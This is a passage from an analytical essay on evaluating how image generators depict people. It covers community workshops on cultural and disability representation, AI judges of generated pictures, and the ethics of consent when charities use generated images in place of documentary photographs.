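None of the benchmarks above compares a generated scene with a photograph of the same scene. The Flickr Foundation's *A Generated Family of Man* (2023) makes that comparison, but it is a design project and does not code or count what the images show. It starts from *The Family of Man*, an exhibition that Edward Steichen organized at the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 1955 to show what people everywhere have in common. The exhibition had 503 photographs from 68 countries. Most were documentary photographs or photojournalism, and many showed people together, eating, working, grieving or fighting.

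Two design students, Juwon Jung and Maya Osaka, remade about 250 photographs from *The Family of Man* with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E. *Creating A Generated Family of Man* (Osaka, 2023) describes their two methods. In one, they wrote a caption for the photograph, revised it at most once and used it as the prompt. In the other, they gave a screenshot of the photograph to a free AI tool that writes social media captions, and used its caption as the prompt. They made about 500 pictures in four weeks.

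The captions the students wrote themselves worked better, but some differences remained. McKenna (2023), who interviewed the students for *When Past Meets Predictive*, reports that the generator gave an Austrian family at a meal stock food and clothes. The students had to add details such as a communal bowl in the centre of the table, which everyone ate from. For some photographs, the generator kept drawing people of the wrong ethnicity through four or five attempts, although the prompt named the right one.

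The automatic captions left out the relationships between people. Al Chang's photograph from the Korean War shows soldiers comforting a grieving American soldier. The captioning tool described it as a peaceful afternoon with a dog, though the photograph contains no dog. Nothing in that caption would lead a generator to draw one man consoling another.

*Zombie Humanism, Generative AI Images, and Photography* (Lewandowski, 2024), a review of the book, concentrates on the photographs of war. One original shows Nazis forcing Jewish families out of the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. The students' prompt mentioned civilians, but the generated version shows a crowd of nearly identical men from behind, with no children. For a photograph of a dead American soldier, the students' caption produced a helmet seen from the front, and the tool's caption produced a blonde woman in a field. Lewandowski calls the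 result "zombie humanism", meaning that the generator revives the look of commercial and social media pictures from the 2010s without the history or politics that gave the original photographs their point. Lewandowski's larger fear is that such pictures will make people doubt real photojournalism.

The ghetto example is the strongest part of this criticism because losing the children changes who the victims are. The soldier in the field is better evidence about the caption tool than about the generator. Bing's filters, which block violent prompts, may also explain some of the changes. The students chose which pictures to print, and the generator they used is now several versions old. George Oates, who runs the foundation, wonders in the book what a later rerun would produce.

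*The Family of Man* is also a poor sample of how people live. Roland Barthes complained in 1956 that the exhibition made social arrangements look natural, and other critics have since made the same complaint. It would be striking if a generator's families looked warmer and more united than Steichen's, but families that looked equally warm might only match Steichen's taste.

A measurement could still use this design if the caption leaves out whatever the researcher wants to measure. If the caption describes a soldier comforting a friend, a picture of comfort shows only that the generator followed the prompt. With the caption "two soldiers sitting on the ground during a war", the researcher can see whether comfort appears without being requested. No single picture can then be wrong, since soldiers sit on the ground for many reasons, so the comparison has to cover many photographs, with many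 seeds for each caption and coders who answer the same questions about the photographs and the generated images.

For the hospital scene, the researcher might caption 200 ward photographs by listing only the people and the room, generate pictures from those captions, and have coders record who is speaking in both sets. If nurses speak in 40% of the photographs and 10% of the generated pictures, the captions can't explain the difference because they don't mention speech, but the photographers' and editors' preferences might. Wu and colleagues also began with existing captions, but they compared generated pictures with one another rather than with photographs.

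Filters and copyright would both limit such a study. A generator that blocks captions about violence would exclude photographs in which people harm or rescue one another. Copyright kept the Flickr Foundation from printing most of the originals, so it had to design its book to be read alongside the 1955 catalogue. It could reproduce two photographs by Dorothea Lange because they have no known copyright. A benchmark built from such photographs would let other researchers see both the photograph and the generated image in every pair, though most of the scenes would be decades old.

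## What do the people depicted see that a benchmark misses?

Coders can count how often nurses are shown speaking in ward photographs and generated pictures, but they may not know what a nurse's silence means on a particular ward. She might be deferring to the doctor or giving the patient time to take in bad news, and people who work there could often tell which. Anthropologists have long asked the people in their pictures what is going on, and some researchers now ask similar questions of the groups that generated pictures are supposed to show.

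### From a wink to a generated nurse

In Ryle's example, one boy twitches, another winks at a friend, another parodies the wink, and another practises the parody alone. A camera would record the same eyelid movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description, and compared a thick one to a many-layered sandwich with the movement as its bottom slice. Geertz thought anthropologists should work out which of these is happening, which requires knowing what a wink means to the people involved.

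*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to image generators. In the paper, a test is thin if it checks visible details, such as whether a landmark looks right, and thick if it draws on the social meaning that people find in pictures of their own lives. The analogy is limited because an observer can be wrong about whether Ryle's boy meant to wink, while a generated nurse has no intentions. But people who know hospitals can still judge what the scene would mean in a real ward, and whether it would happen there.

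### Workshops in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India

Qadri and colleagues worked with 37 people, 11 each in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 in India, and local research partners helped recruit them. Each person wrote prompts that combined an identity with a landmark or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. One researcher generated the pictures, and each participant commented alone on their own set. The researchers deliberately left the words "good" and "representation" undefined.

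The participants then met for about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. They compared their judgments, revised prompts in an image generator and discussed the results. The researchers used the comments and transcripts to identify five dimensions on which participants judged the pictures.

| Dimension | What people asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look as it should? | Sri Lankans couldn't get an accurate picture of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest building |
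| Missingness | Is something absent that people would expect? | Pictures of Sri Lanka had no beaches, railway stations or post offices |
| Specificity | Does the picture fit this group or only a neighbouring one? | A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in one picture looked Arab |
| Coherence | Do the parts of the scene belong together, including what people are doing? | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
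| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about the people in it? | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which participants linked to Western stereotypes |

Researchers could test some of these complaints by counting. For example, they could compare the share of men with beards in the pictures with the share in Pakistan, but they might not think to do so without the workshop. Participants also questioned the groups that audits usually count. A Kashmiri woman pointed out that pictures of Muslims may add diversity elsewhere, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. For her, a diverse set would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim.

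### Boating at the gurdwara

Coherence is the dimension most relevant to measuring interaction, because it covers what people do with one another in a given place. The Indian participant who objected to the boats said that boating "is never done in a religious place like a gurudwara". A program checking the picture against its prompt could have found the building and the people and passed the picture. A coder looking for signs of hierarchy would probably have recorded a relaxed group outing.

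Two Pakistani participants made similar objections. One said that the women in a picture of a press club wore jewellery and looked as if they were at a picnic, when women go there to protest. The other said that a picture of a tomb seemed to show preaching, though most people visit it as tourists. The press club picture could do well in an audit that counted women in public places, because it showed several enjoying themselves. But it left out the protest, much as the police station illustration in *Exhibit A-i* left out the refugee's long wait.

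The same problem could arise in the hospital scene. In many South Asian hospitals, relatives feed and wash patients, so a bedside with no relative might look odd to people there. A foreign coder who saw a daughter feeding her mother while the nurse stood by might record the scene as neglect.

Qadri and colleagues quote only a few comments about what people were doing, and most of their other examples are about clothes, buildings and objects. They don't count how many pictures failed on each dimension, so the workshops show that generators make such mistakes but not how often.

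### Older ways of asking

In photo-elicitation, a researcher shows people photographs during an interview and asks about them. The photographer and anthropologist John Collier introduced the term in 1957, after finding in a Canadian study that people gave fuller answers in interviews with photographs than in interviews without them. The sociologist Douglas Harper later showed older dairy farmers in New York State documentary photographs from the 1940s. An outside coder would have seen men working in a field, but the farmers could explain that neighbours used to exchange labour, so a man helping with someone else's harvest was owed help with his own.

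The French anthropologist Jean Rouch showed his films to the people in them and called the practice shared anthropology. In the 1950s he took a film of a hippopotamus hunt back to the hunters in Niger. He had added a traditional hunting tune to the chase, and the hunters objected that a hunt needs silence, because a hippopotamus that heard music would escape. Rouch removed the tune. It was a real hunting tune, correct but incoherent in Qadri's terms, so few foreign viewers would have noticed anything wrong.

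Photovoice gives cameras to the people being studied. Caroline Wang and Mary Ann Burris developed it in the 1990s with village women in Yunnan, in south-west China, who photographed their daily lives and discussed the results. One picture showed the need for childcare: a woman weeding a cornfield while her baby lay alone at the edge. The women chose what was worth photographing, whereas coders can only classify the pictures they receive. Like documentary photographers, the women were still selective, and they may have avoided subjects that embarrassed them or their neighbours.

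Some people now want communities to train their own image generators. *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?*, an opinion piece from Bond, a British network of charities, gives the hypothetical example of a women's cooperative in Bangladesh training a generator on its own photographs. *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) describes a similar project that has already begun. In 2023 the project team asked 18 members of Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru to make pictures of themselves with Midjourney. The participants largely disliked the stereotyped results but were enthusiastic about controlling how the pictures were made. The team then started building generators that run offline and that participants can train on their own textile patterns, clothing and facial features.

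Rauh and colleagues summarise the reactions without counting them, so it isn't clear how many of the 18 were enthusiastic. If the enthusiasm was widespread, a score based only on the finished pictures would have reflected the disappointment but missed what people valued.

### Disabled people and generated pictures

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. The participants found that generators repeatedly produced the same reductive types, and suggested showing several varied pictures for each prompt.

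Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) made 119,680 pictures with 17 generators for *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*. With every generator, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced pictures with wheelchairs. The groups of pictures dominated by wheelchairs or blindfolds also had the highest CLIPScores for disability, so a developer who used that score to choose pictures would favour these stereotypes.

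Before analysing the pictures, Lichtenberg and colleagues cropped each one to its largest person so that the background wouldn't affect the results. A case in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a crop can remove. In that study, the leaders of three disability organisations, two Kenyan and one American, chose photographs to represent their communities. The American leader had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage and recropped it to include the audience, who belonged to the same community. The new crop showed people enjoying themselves together, whereas viewers who couldn't see the audience might have thought that the entertainers were being exploited.

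Two other cases from Thieme and colleagues concern role assignment and gaze. The leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments chose a photograph of a blind shopkeeper and a sighted assistant arranging goods on shelves. A coder recording who was helping whom might see a blind woman receiving help, but the leader described an owner whose system lets her manage her stock with little support. The American leader talked about average-height people staring at someone with dwarfism, which an audit would probably mark as disrespectful. She said she would feel validated if some generated pictures still included this staring, because it is part of her community's experience.

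Prompting doesn't always get such details into a picture. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a woman who had once had a blind client asked DALL·E 3 for a blind woman pouring milk with a finger inside the glass to feel when it was full. None of its five attempts showed the gesture, and she began to doubt that blind people did it. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025), 21 people with disabilities or health conditions wrote and edited their own prompts, but rewording largely failed to improve the pictures.

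Mack and colleagues also tried to turn the focus groups' complaints into a codebook. They reduced 17 stereotypes to four that a coder could find in a single picture: pity, extraordinary powers, illness or death, and wrongly drawn equipment. This left out any stereotype that only appears across a set of pictures, such as too many wheelchairs. The average kappa, which measures agreement between coders beyond chance, was 0.66. For illness or death, the coders agreed on 90% of the pictures, but kappa was only 0.37 because the category was rare.

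An AI judge had more trouble. In a set of 50 pictures, it found no stereotype in 17 of the 40 that the researchers had chosen as stereotyped. It also flagged pictures that a disabled person wanted. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful picture and kept prompting until she got one with the anger and stress she knew from her own life. The judge flagged the result as inviting pity, and she disagreed. The codebook was based on disabled people's experiences, but its rule about pity didn't fit hers.

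### When the people depicted disagree

Participants in the Pakistani workshop disagreed about whether pictures should be flattering or realistic. One asked whether the group wanted AI to leave out the electricity poles, and thought it would be inaccurate to always show the country favourably. Another said that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, but "we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles". Participants also disagreed about traditional dress. One woman argued that the pictures should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. A man replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

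That last argument is about proportions, which a set of pictures can show better than a single one. The workshop can't settle whether the share should be one in four or one in twenty, but it showed that clothing was worth counting and that Pakistanis disagreed about how outsiders would interpret it. Qadri and colleagues treat such disagreement as a finding and argue that discussion helps people work out what they want. Confident speakers can also sway the rest, so Qadri and colleagues had good reason to collect individual judgments before the discussion.

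Small groups can't speak for a whole culture, and their members may not know how others in it live. Two Pakistani participants from the north described different celebrations of the spring festival Nauroz, one with egg-breaking contests and the other with music and sport. A woman from Punjab had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. In Kenya, 16 blind and partially sighted people from Nairobi worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. Their organisation had assumed there were no blind farmers, but its leader found many when he visited the countryside and added farming to its collection.

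The participants in Qadri's study were also younger and better educated than the populations they came from. Seventeen of the 37 were under 25, only four were 45 or older, and 31 had studied at university. The woman who objected to the boats, a postgraduate from Punjab in her late forties or early fifties, also said that women no longer covered their heads, even in villages. But a large Pew Research Center survey of India, published in 2021, found that most women there, including most Sikh women, still covered their heads outside the home. People who know a place well can explain what a head covering means and still misjudge how common it is.

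### Turning a workshop into a test

Workshops take time, and another group or facilitator might reach different conclusions. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the results repeatable. They held workshops with 27 people, who were either blind or partially sighted people in Britain or residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in India, and turned the comments on six objects into lists of yes-or-no criteria that an AI judge could apply.

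The participants had knowledge that GPT-4o's output lacked. When the researchers prompted the model for its own criteria, the output required a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, to have a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. Participants judging a guide cane, which blind people hold diagonally in front of them, ruled out wooden walking sticks because their users are mostly sighted.

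But the participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures, and the researchers dropped the most contested criteria, including whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. In Britain, red bands on a white cane mean the user is deaf as well as blind, so that criterion may have mattered most to a minority within the group. A list of agreed criteria is easier to apply but can leave out people whose experience differs.

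Johnson and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's judgments with a researcher's on 50 new pictures of each object. The last column below shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o agreed with researcher | Rejecting everything would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
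| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The AI judge beat that crude rule only for the guide cane. Agreement of 78% to 88% therefore looks better than it is, because the generators drew most of the objects badly and almost any strict judge would usually have been right. GPT-4o did worst on criteria about shape and spatial arrangement, such as the dots in a braille cell, where it agreed with the researcher 39% of the time. Codes for interaction also depend on spatial arrangement, such as who leans over whom and who faces away, so they might be at least as hard for it.

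Qadri and colleagues accept that thin measures suit questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a picture shows the Lotus Tower correctly, and they quote the anthropologist John Jackson's view that thin description is a necessary starting point. They acknowledge that thick evaluation takes time and investment and is hard to scale, and they don't claim that their findings hold outside the places they studied. They also say further research needs to test which dimensions suit which kind of evaluation.

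## Whose consent does a generated picture of people need?

Someone facing a documentary photographer can refuse before the picture is taken, and photographers and charities call a proper agreement "informed consent". A generated picture has nobody in it to ask. The people in Qadri and colleagues' workshops could object to a picture of their group only after a generator had made it. Some aid agencies now use generated pictures where they once sent photographers to people in trouble.

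### What a person agrees to

Consent in documentary practice covers being photographed, a particular use of the picture, and the right to change one's mind later. On the sample research form in *Photography and video in research* (2025), participants initial or thumbprint a separate box for each statement, including that they can have the filming stopped at any time and that dropping out won't affect their medical care.

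Consent to a particular use of a picture takes the most explaining. Bond's *Putting the people in the pictures first* (2024), a set of guidelines for aid charities, requires staff to tell people why they want the picture, what they will make with it and where it will appear, and to show them examples. Staff should also ask whether there is anyone the person would not want to see it. Bond reads the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as ruling out indefinite consent, so a charity must name an end date and ask again if it wants to keep using the picture. For children, Bond suggests retiring a picture after three years or on the child's 18th birthday, whichever comes first.

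Bond tells charities to explain the limits of withdrawing consent. A charity can take a picture off its website and promise not to use it again, but it can't recall printed leaflets.

Scenes of people interacting need consent from more people than portraits do. Bond advises asking patients in a treatment centre individually, and asking staff as well, so a photographer in the hospital room would need consent from the doctor, the nurse and the patient. If each agreed four times in five, independently of the others, all three would agree only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). For sensitive crowd scenes, Bond suggests blurring anyone who hasn't agreed. This protects them, but a coder can no longer tell where they are looking.

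### Four claims on an invented nurse

If a generator makes the hospital scene, four groups of people might still have a claim on the picture of the nurse: those whose photographs trained the generator, a real person the user set out to copy, a stranger who happens to look like her, and nurses in general.

An image generator learns what nurses look like from photographs of real nurses. Some of them had signed a release for a stock agency, and others had let a colleague post a snapshot, but few are likely to have expected the pictures to be used to train a generator. A licence from the photographer, who usually owns the copyright, doesn't establish that the nurse consented. Withdrawing consent is harder still, because deleting a photograph from the training set doesn't change a generator already trained on it.

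*Truth in the Age of Machines* (Elabasy, 2025) describes a generated likeness as a collage of thousands of scraped images of people who never agreed to be in a dataset. Arwa Elabasy works for Fairpicture, a photography company that sells an app for recording consent. The word "collage" is misleading for most generated faces, but in 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training photographs of people almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the training set.

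Copying a real person on purpose is the simplest case. The user knows whom to ask, and that person can agree to the likeness, limit its use and later withdraw consent, much as they could with a photograph. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), however, someone turned a picture of Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her agreement.

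Accidental resemblance is harder, because nobody knows beforehand whom to ask. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the invented nurse for acquaintances to confuse them. A country of 50 million people would then have about 50 such people, so a resemblance is almost certain. The chance that at least one of them lives in a given district of 100,000 people is about one in ten. The resemblance is harmless if the picture shows a nurse in a leaflet, but it could harm someone who looks like the woman in a campaign about rape or HIV, particularly if the caption names the district. Clearly labelling the picture as generated removes most of this danger, as long as the label stays with the picture when people share it.

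Nobody can consent on behalf of all nurses or all Somali refugees. The last section's participants disagreed about electricity poles and headscarves, and letting any member of a group veto a picture would rule out nearly every picture. Novelists also write about nurses without asking them. So I think this fourth claim is closer to a claim to fair treatment and some say in how the group is depicted than to a claim to consent. The claim is stronger when an organisation raises money in the group's name.

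### Pictures of poverty for sale

Arsenii Alenichev, who ran the interviews with charity photographers and the 2023 Midjourney test, has since collected generated pictures from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. DESIblitz, a British news site, reports that he has over 100, including pictures of children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a short comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) named this trend "poverty porn 2.0".

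Stock sites sell similar pictures. A search for "poverty" on Adobe Stock and Freepik brings up scores of generated images, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told the *Guardian* that customers drive the demand and that the platform can do nothing about it. Gareth Benest of the International Broadcasting Trust, a British media charity, looked through such sites for *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (2025) and found pictures of foreign doctors bringing medicine to the needy and volunteers in baseball caps embracing African children. Midjourney kept producing the same roles in Alenichev's test.

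The United Nations published a video with generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict, then took it down after the *Guardian* asked about it. A Plan International video with generated pictures stayed online.

Alenichev, a critic of the practice, told the newspaper that organisations are turning to such pictures because "it's cheap and you don't need to bother with consent and everything". *The elephant in the room*, the 2024 article by Alenichev and colleagues, notes that a photoshoot can cost thousands of dollars and take days to arrange, and that organisations such as Amnesty International and the World Health Organization had already used generated pictures. In medical teaching, by contrast, *Advancing Innovation in Medical Presentations* reports that many works mention not needing a patient's consent as a benefit.

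The collection shows that agencies use these pictures and what the worst of them look like. It doesn't show how common they are, because Alenichev was looking for examples and nobody knows the total number of campaign pictures. PetaPixel gives the collection's size only as "hundreds", which is another reason not to calculate a percentage from it.

### Protecting people by inventing them

The best argument for generated pictures concerns people who could be killed because of a photograph. One South Asian photographer told Alenichev and colleagues about a brief that asked for women's faces in a refugee community where, the photographer said, families had killed women after their pictures came out. The client also wanted signed consent, but a consent form wouldn't make such a picture safe. A generated face would at least put no real woman at risk, provided the caption and background didn't identify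 one.

Some people are also in no state to consent. Bond warns that someone who has just come off a rescue boat may agree in desperation, without understanding how the picture could harm them later. A small child can't foresee that harm at all. Bond therefore accepts generated pictures where photographs would endanger people or are impossible to take, as long as the caption identifies the picture as AI-generated and, where relevant, explains why.

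Bond also accepts generated pictures from small charities with little money, while warning that they are not a way to avoid consent issues. These positions are hard to reconcile, because interpreters, advance visits and giving people time to think make up much of the cost of careful consent. When a charity generates a picture to save money, part of what it saves is the cost of getting consent.

### What disappears with the consent form

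Benest replies that the people, places and problems in such pictures are still exploited, even if no individual posed for them. Elabasy similarly argues that every invented face points to someone real. Readers who think only individuals can be wronged will find this unconvincing, and can fairly ask who has lost anything.

A more practical objection is that asking for consent gives the photographed person a chance to correct the picture. Bond wants people to know that they can change the set-up, leave questions unanswered or stop altogether, and it asks charities to read back key parts of the interview afterwards. A woman who learns that the campaign is about helpless mothers can say that she runs a shop. The user of a generator gets no such correction, and because the generator was trained on decades of charity photographs, it will probably produce the helpless mother. On this view, the stereotypes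 and the missing consent are connected, because the same conversation could have dealt with both.

Campaigns can restore some of that conversation. Benest praises *Gallery of Hope*, for which the charity Breast Cancer Now worked with women who have incurable breast cancer to make pictures of the futures they imagined for themselves. Survivors of detention also helped make the pictures in *Exhibit A-i*, which the documentary photographers disliked. Agencies can therefore sometimes ask the people whose lives a generated picture shows, and an agency that says it can't should explain why.

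Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, added a section on AI to its image policy in 2025. It kept the principle that pictures of people should be equitable and accurate and should counter stereotypes. This principle covers how a group appears, which an audit could test, but it doesn't give anyone in the group a say.

### Signatures in the queue for treatment

Defenders of generated pictures can also point out that consent for real photographs was often poor. All 29 photographers in Alenichev's interviews had run into problems with it. Many forms were in English or in dense legal language. One photographer thought the forms did more harm than good, because people used to showing an identity card and signing something to get their medicine would think the photograph was part of their treatment. Another described field teams handing out soap and wash tubs after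 the pictures were taken. In South Asia, some people feared any paper that needed a signature, because moneylenders had used signed blank forms to take land.

A photographer in a remote village in South East Asia at first denied being a doctor, but then let patients go on believing it for fear of losing their trust. Those patients may well have agreed to be photographed, but they thought they were agreeing to a doctor's request.

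Consent records are scarce elsewhere too. *The use of imagery in global health* (Charani, Shariq and colleagues, 2023) examined pictures in reports on vaccination and drug-resistant infections and found no evidence of consent for intrusive and out-of-context images, particularly of children in poorer countries. The people pictured may still have been asked, but a publisher without records can't show that they were. *The Use and Creation of Photographic Imagery in Global Health* (Harrison, Kalbarczyk and Nonyane, 2025) describes consent as typically "questionable or nonexistent" when visiting photographers take the pictures.

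Even carefully obtained consent can fail to protect people. For six years, a photographer in southern Africa photographed a woman living with HIV, with signed consent forms and a close relationship. Years later, the woman or a friend searched for her name online and found the pictures. Most of her community probably hadn't known her status, and she arrived at a hospital in great distress. The photographer had every right to use the pictures but contacted one organisation after another until they were gone.

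That story supports both sides. A generated picture would have spared her, but she could get the pictures removed because she was a real person with a link to a photographer who felt responsible for her. In another case, a three-year-old girl died about a week after her mother agreed to a photograph, and the client kept using it although the photographer wished it would stop. The failure was that nobody went back to the mother, and an agency could fix that without giving up photographs.

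### Faces lent to people in danger

David France's 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* is a useful test of these arguments because it combines computer-made faces with unusually thorough consent. It follows activists who help gay and lesbian people escape persecution in Chechnya, a Russian republic. The people escaping could have been killed if they were recognized. Jake Coyle reported for the Associated Press that France promised to disguise them before he knew how he would do it.

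The team settled on replacing each person's face with someone else's while keeping the expressions. Thomson's *Digital Disguise* reports that 22 people needed protection and that 22 volunteers, LGBTQ activists in New York and California, lent their faces. The volunteers sat in front of nine cameras while the team recreated the lighting of each scene. Machine learning then mapped the volunteers' features onto the people in the footage, matching each blink. Other volunteers supplied the voices.

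Everyone whose face the team used or hid could therefore agree to it. France told Trevor Hogg of the magazine *VFX Voice* that the escapers first gave only a conditional release, under which they would see the disguised scenes in security reviews and have the final say. The filmmakers learned only from these reviews that a jacket had been a gift, that a piece of jewellery was a family heirloom, and that one man's head shape would have identified him. The team altered such details and often replaced the view from a window with a view of another country.

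The team also made the disguise visible to viewers. An opening text explains it, a soft halo surrounds each altered face, and the effect is stronger in the first 20 shots so that audiences learn to recognise it. France feared that the faces would put people off, so Thalia Wheatley, a Dartmouth psychologist, tested several versions on 109 students. France says the chosen version scored slightly higher for empathy than an uncovered face.

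People hiding from their own families were able to review the film scene by scene, so danger alone doesn't excuse an agency from asking for consent. The film also shows that a synthetic face isn't always a way around consent. Ryan Laney, who developed the software, rejects the word "deepfake" for it because he considers deepfakes non-consensual by nature.

But most agencies couldn't copy the method. The work took months, finished a week before the premiere, and relied on backing that a charity's communications team doesn't have. The accounts also come from the filmmakers, so they show what the escapers could object to, but not how free they felt to object while they depended on the activists for their safety.

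The film shows its subjects with other people's faces, but the gestures are their own. When one person comforts another, a camera recorded it, so a coder measuring interaction could count who comforted whom, though not what the view from the window shows. A campaign picture of an invented survivor takes everything, including the gesture, from other people's photographs.

### What the law protects

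Likeness law mostly concerns people whom someone has copied, so an invented nurse who copies nobody falls outside all the rules described here. In October 2026 Denmark's culture minister put forward a bill against sharing lifelike digital copies of a person's appearance or voice without consent (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026; The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026). B.T. adds that the bill is meant to make technology companies remove illegal copies quickly. It still needed parliament's approval, and the minister hoped it would take effect at the new year. In Britain, the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2015 that English law has no general right in one's own image. Rihanna still won that case, over a T-shirt, because buyers might have thought she had approved it. In the United States,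 the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images of identifiable people, including generated ones, and states have their own likeness laws, such as Tennessee's 2024 act protecting a person's name, photograph and voice.

The rules on training photographs mostly protect whoever owns the copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The rights holder for a photograph of a hospital ward is usually the photographer or the agency. The nurse in it has to rely on data protection law, which treats a recognisable photograph of her as personal data, and she may not know that the photograph is in a training set. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its photographs, and Getty sought to appeal.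 American lawsuits have also been largely about copyright, particularly whether training counts as fair use. The outcome of these disputes did not depend on what the people in the photographs had agreed to.

### Counting consent

An auditor can't determine consent by looking at a picture. A generator trained only on photographs whose subjects signed releases could produce the same picture of a nurse as one trained on whatever its developer found online. Auditors have to measure consent from records, and each of the four claims needs separate records.

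| Whose claim | What an auditor could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training photographs | Pictures with a release that mentions training, and opt-out requests that the developer carried out | People who never learned that their picture was used |
| A person copied on purpose | Likenesses with a dated agreement to that use | Pressure to agree |
| Someone who looks similar | Complaints received, and how quickly the publisher acted | People who never saw the picture |
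| The group | Pictures that members reviewed, and changes made as a result | Members who would have disagreed |

The share of pictures that have consent can depend heavily on how consent is defined. Suppose a charity has 1,000 photographs. It can find a consent form for 700 of them, the form is still in date for 560, and the form mentions AI training for 14. The charity could truthfully report that 70% of its pictures have consent, but if it gave the library to a developer for AI training, the relevant figure would be 1.4%.

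Harrison and colleagues propose that universities build libraries of consented pictures, partly by having trained staff pick openly licensed ones from the internet. An open licence gives only the photographer's permission to reuse the picture, so staff would still need evidence that the person in it had agreed. A low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent, because people rarely opt out of something they haven't heard of. A viewer may be able to learn from a label in the file that a generator made the picture and nobody posed for it, but not whose photographs the generator learned from.

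The same questions apply to researchers who use documentary photographs as a reference. A patient who agreed to appear in a hospital leaflet hasn't agreed to let strangers code the scene, or to let a researcher send the picture to a commercial AI judge. People interviewed by Cardoso Pinto and colleagues wanted consent to cover future uses from the beginning, and they wanted to see the form only at the end of the conversation. A researcher would therefore do best to ask for consent while the photographer is still on the ward.

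Asking properly for consent also changes the reference photographs, because some people will refuse. Suppose a photographer asks permission to photograph 200 bedside conversations. In the 120 where everyone agrees, the doctor looks at the patient in 72, or 60%. In the 80 where someone refuses, the doctor would have been looking at the patient in only 32, or 40%, perhaps because patients who feel ignored are less willing to be photographed. The true figure for the ward is 104 out of 200, or 52%, so a generator that matched the photographs exactly would make doctors look more attentive than they were. With the hospital's and the patients' permission, an observer could tally where doctors look, without recording names or taking pictures, to measure how far the refusals had shifted the figure.

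## How could one audit combine these methods?

Tallying where doctors look would correct one fault in one set of reference photographs. The other methods have faults too, and a single audit could use some methods to check others. The example here covers one scene, a health worker visiting a family at home. Nobody has run this proposed audit and all its results are invented, though real projects have tried most of its parts.

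A home visit is a useful scene because the health worker knows more about medicine but is a guest in someone else's house, so either the worker or the host could reasonably take the lead. The audit sets the visit near Mbale, in eastern Uganda, because a public collection has photographs of home visits there.

### Twenty briefs

The researcher writes 20 prompts the way a picture editor would brief a photographer. One might be "A community health worker visits a family near Mbale, Uganda, to ask about a child's fever". The others vary the reason for the visit, the relatives at home and the room. The researcher leaves out who speaks, sits or smiles, because the audit measures those things.

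Real briefs often include more requirements. One photographer told Alenichev and colleagues that agencies want bright, shadowless pictures with uncluttered backgrounds, and that meeting those requirements meant staging the scene. The same instructions would probably make a generator's images look more like stock photographs, so the researcher should test them in a separate set of prompts.

The generator then makes 50 images for each prompt, each from a new random seed. Tang and colleagues published the image sizes and other settings for most of their seven generators, and switched off automatic prompt rewriting for one, Qwen-Image-2. The researcher should switch off rewriting wherever a product allows it, because a rewritten prompt might add that the health worker is standing.

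Images made this way can show how one version of one generator handles this kind of request in English, but not how it depicts health workers in general.

### Two hundred photographs

For the documentary reference set, the researcher could start with Images of Empowerment, a free online collection. The Hewlett Foundation, an American funder of reproductive health work, commissioned Getty Images to photograph its grantees in Kenya, Uganda and Senegal. This produced about 400 pictures with releases from everyone shown, including one of a community health worker discussing family planning with a woman at her home in Mbale. By March 2020 the collection had more than 2,000 pictures from 11 countries, with captions identifying the people shown, according to Creative Commons' *The Hewlett and Packard Foundations Share Women's Stories Through Openly Licensed Images*.

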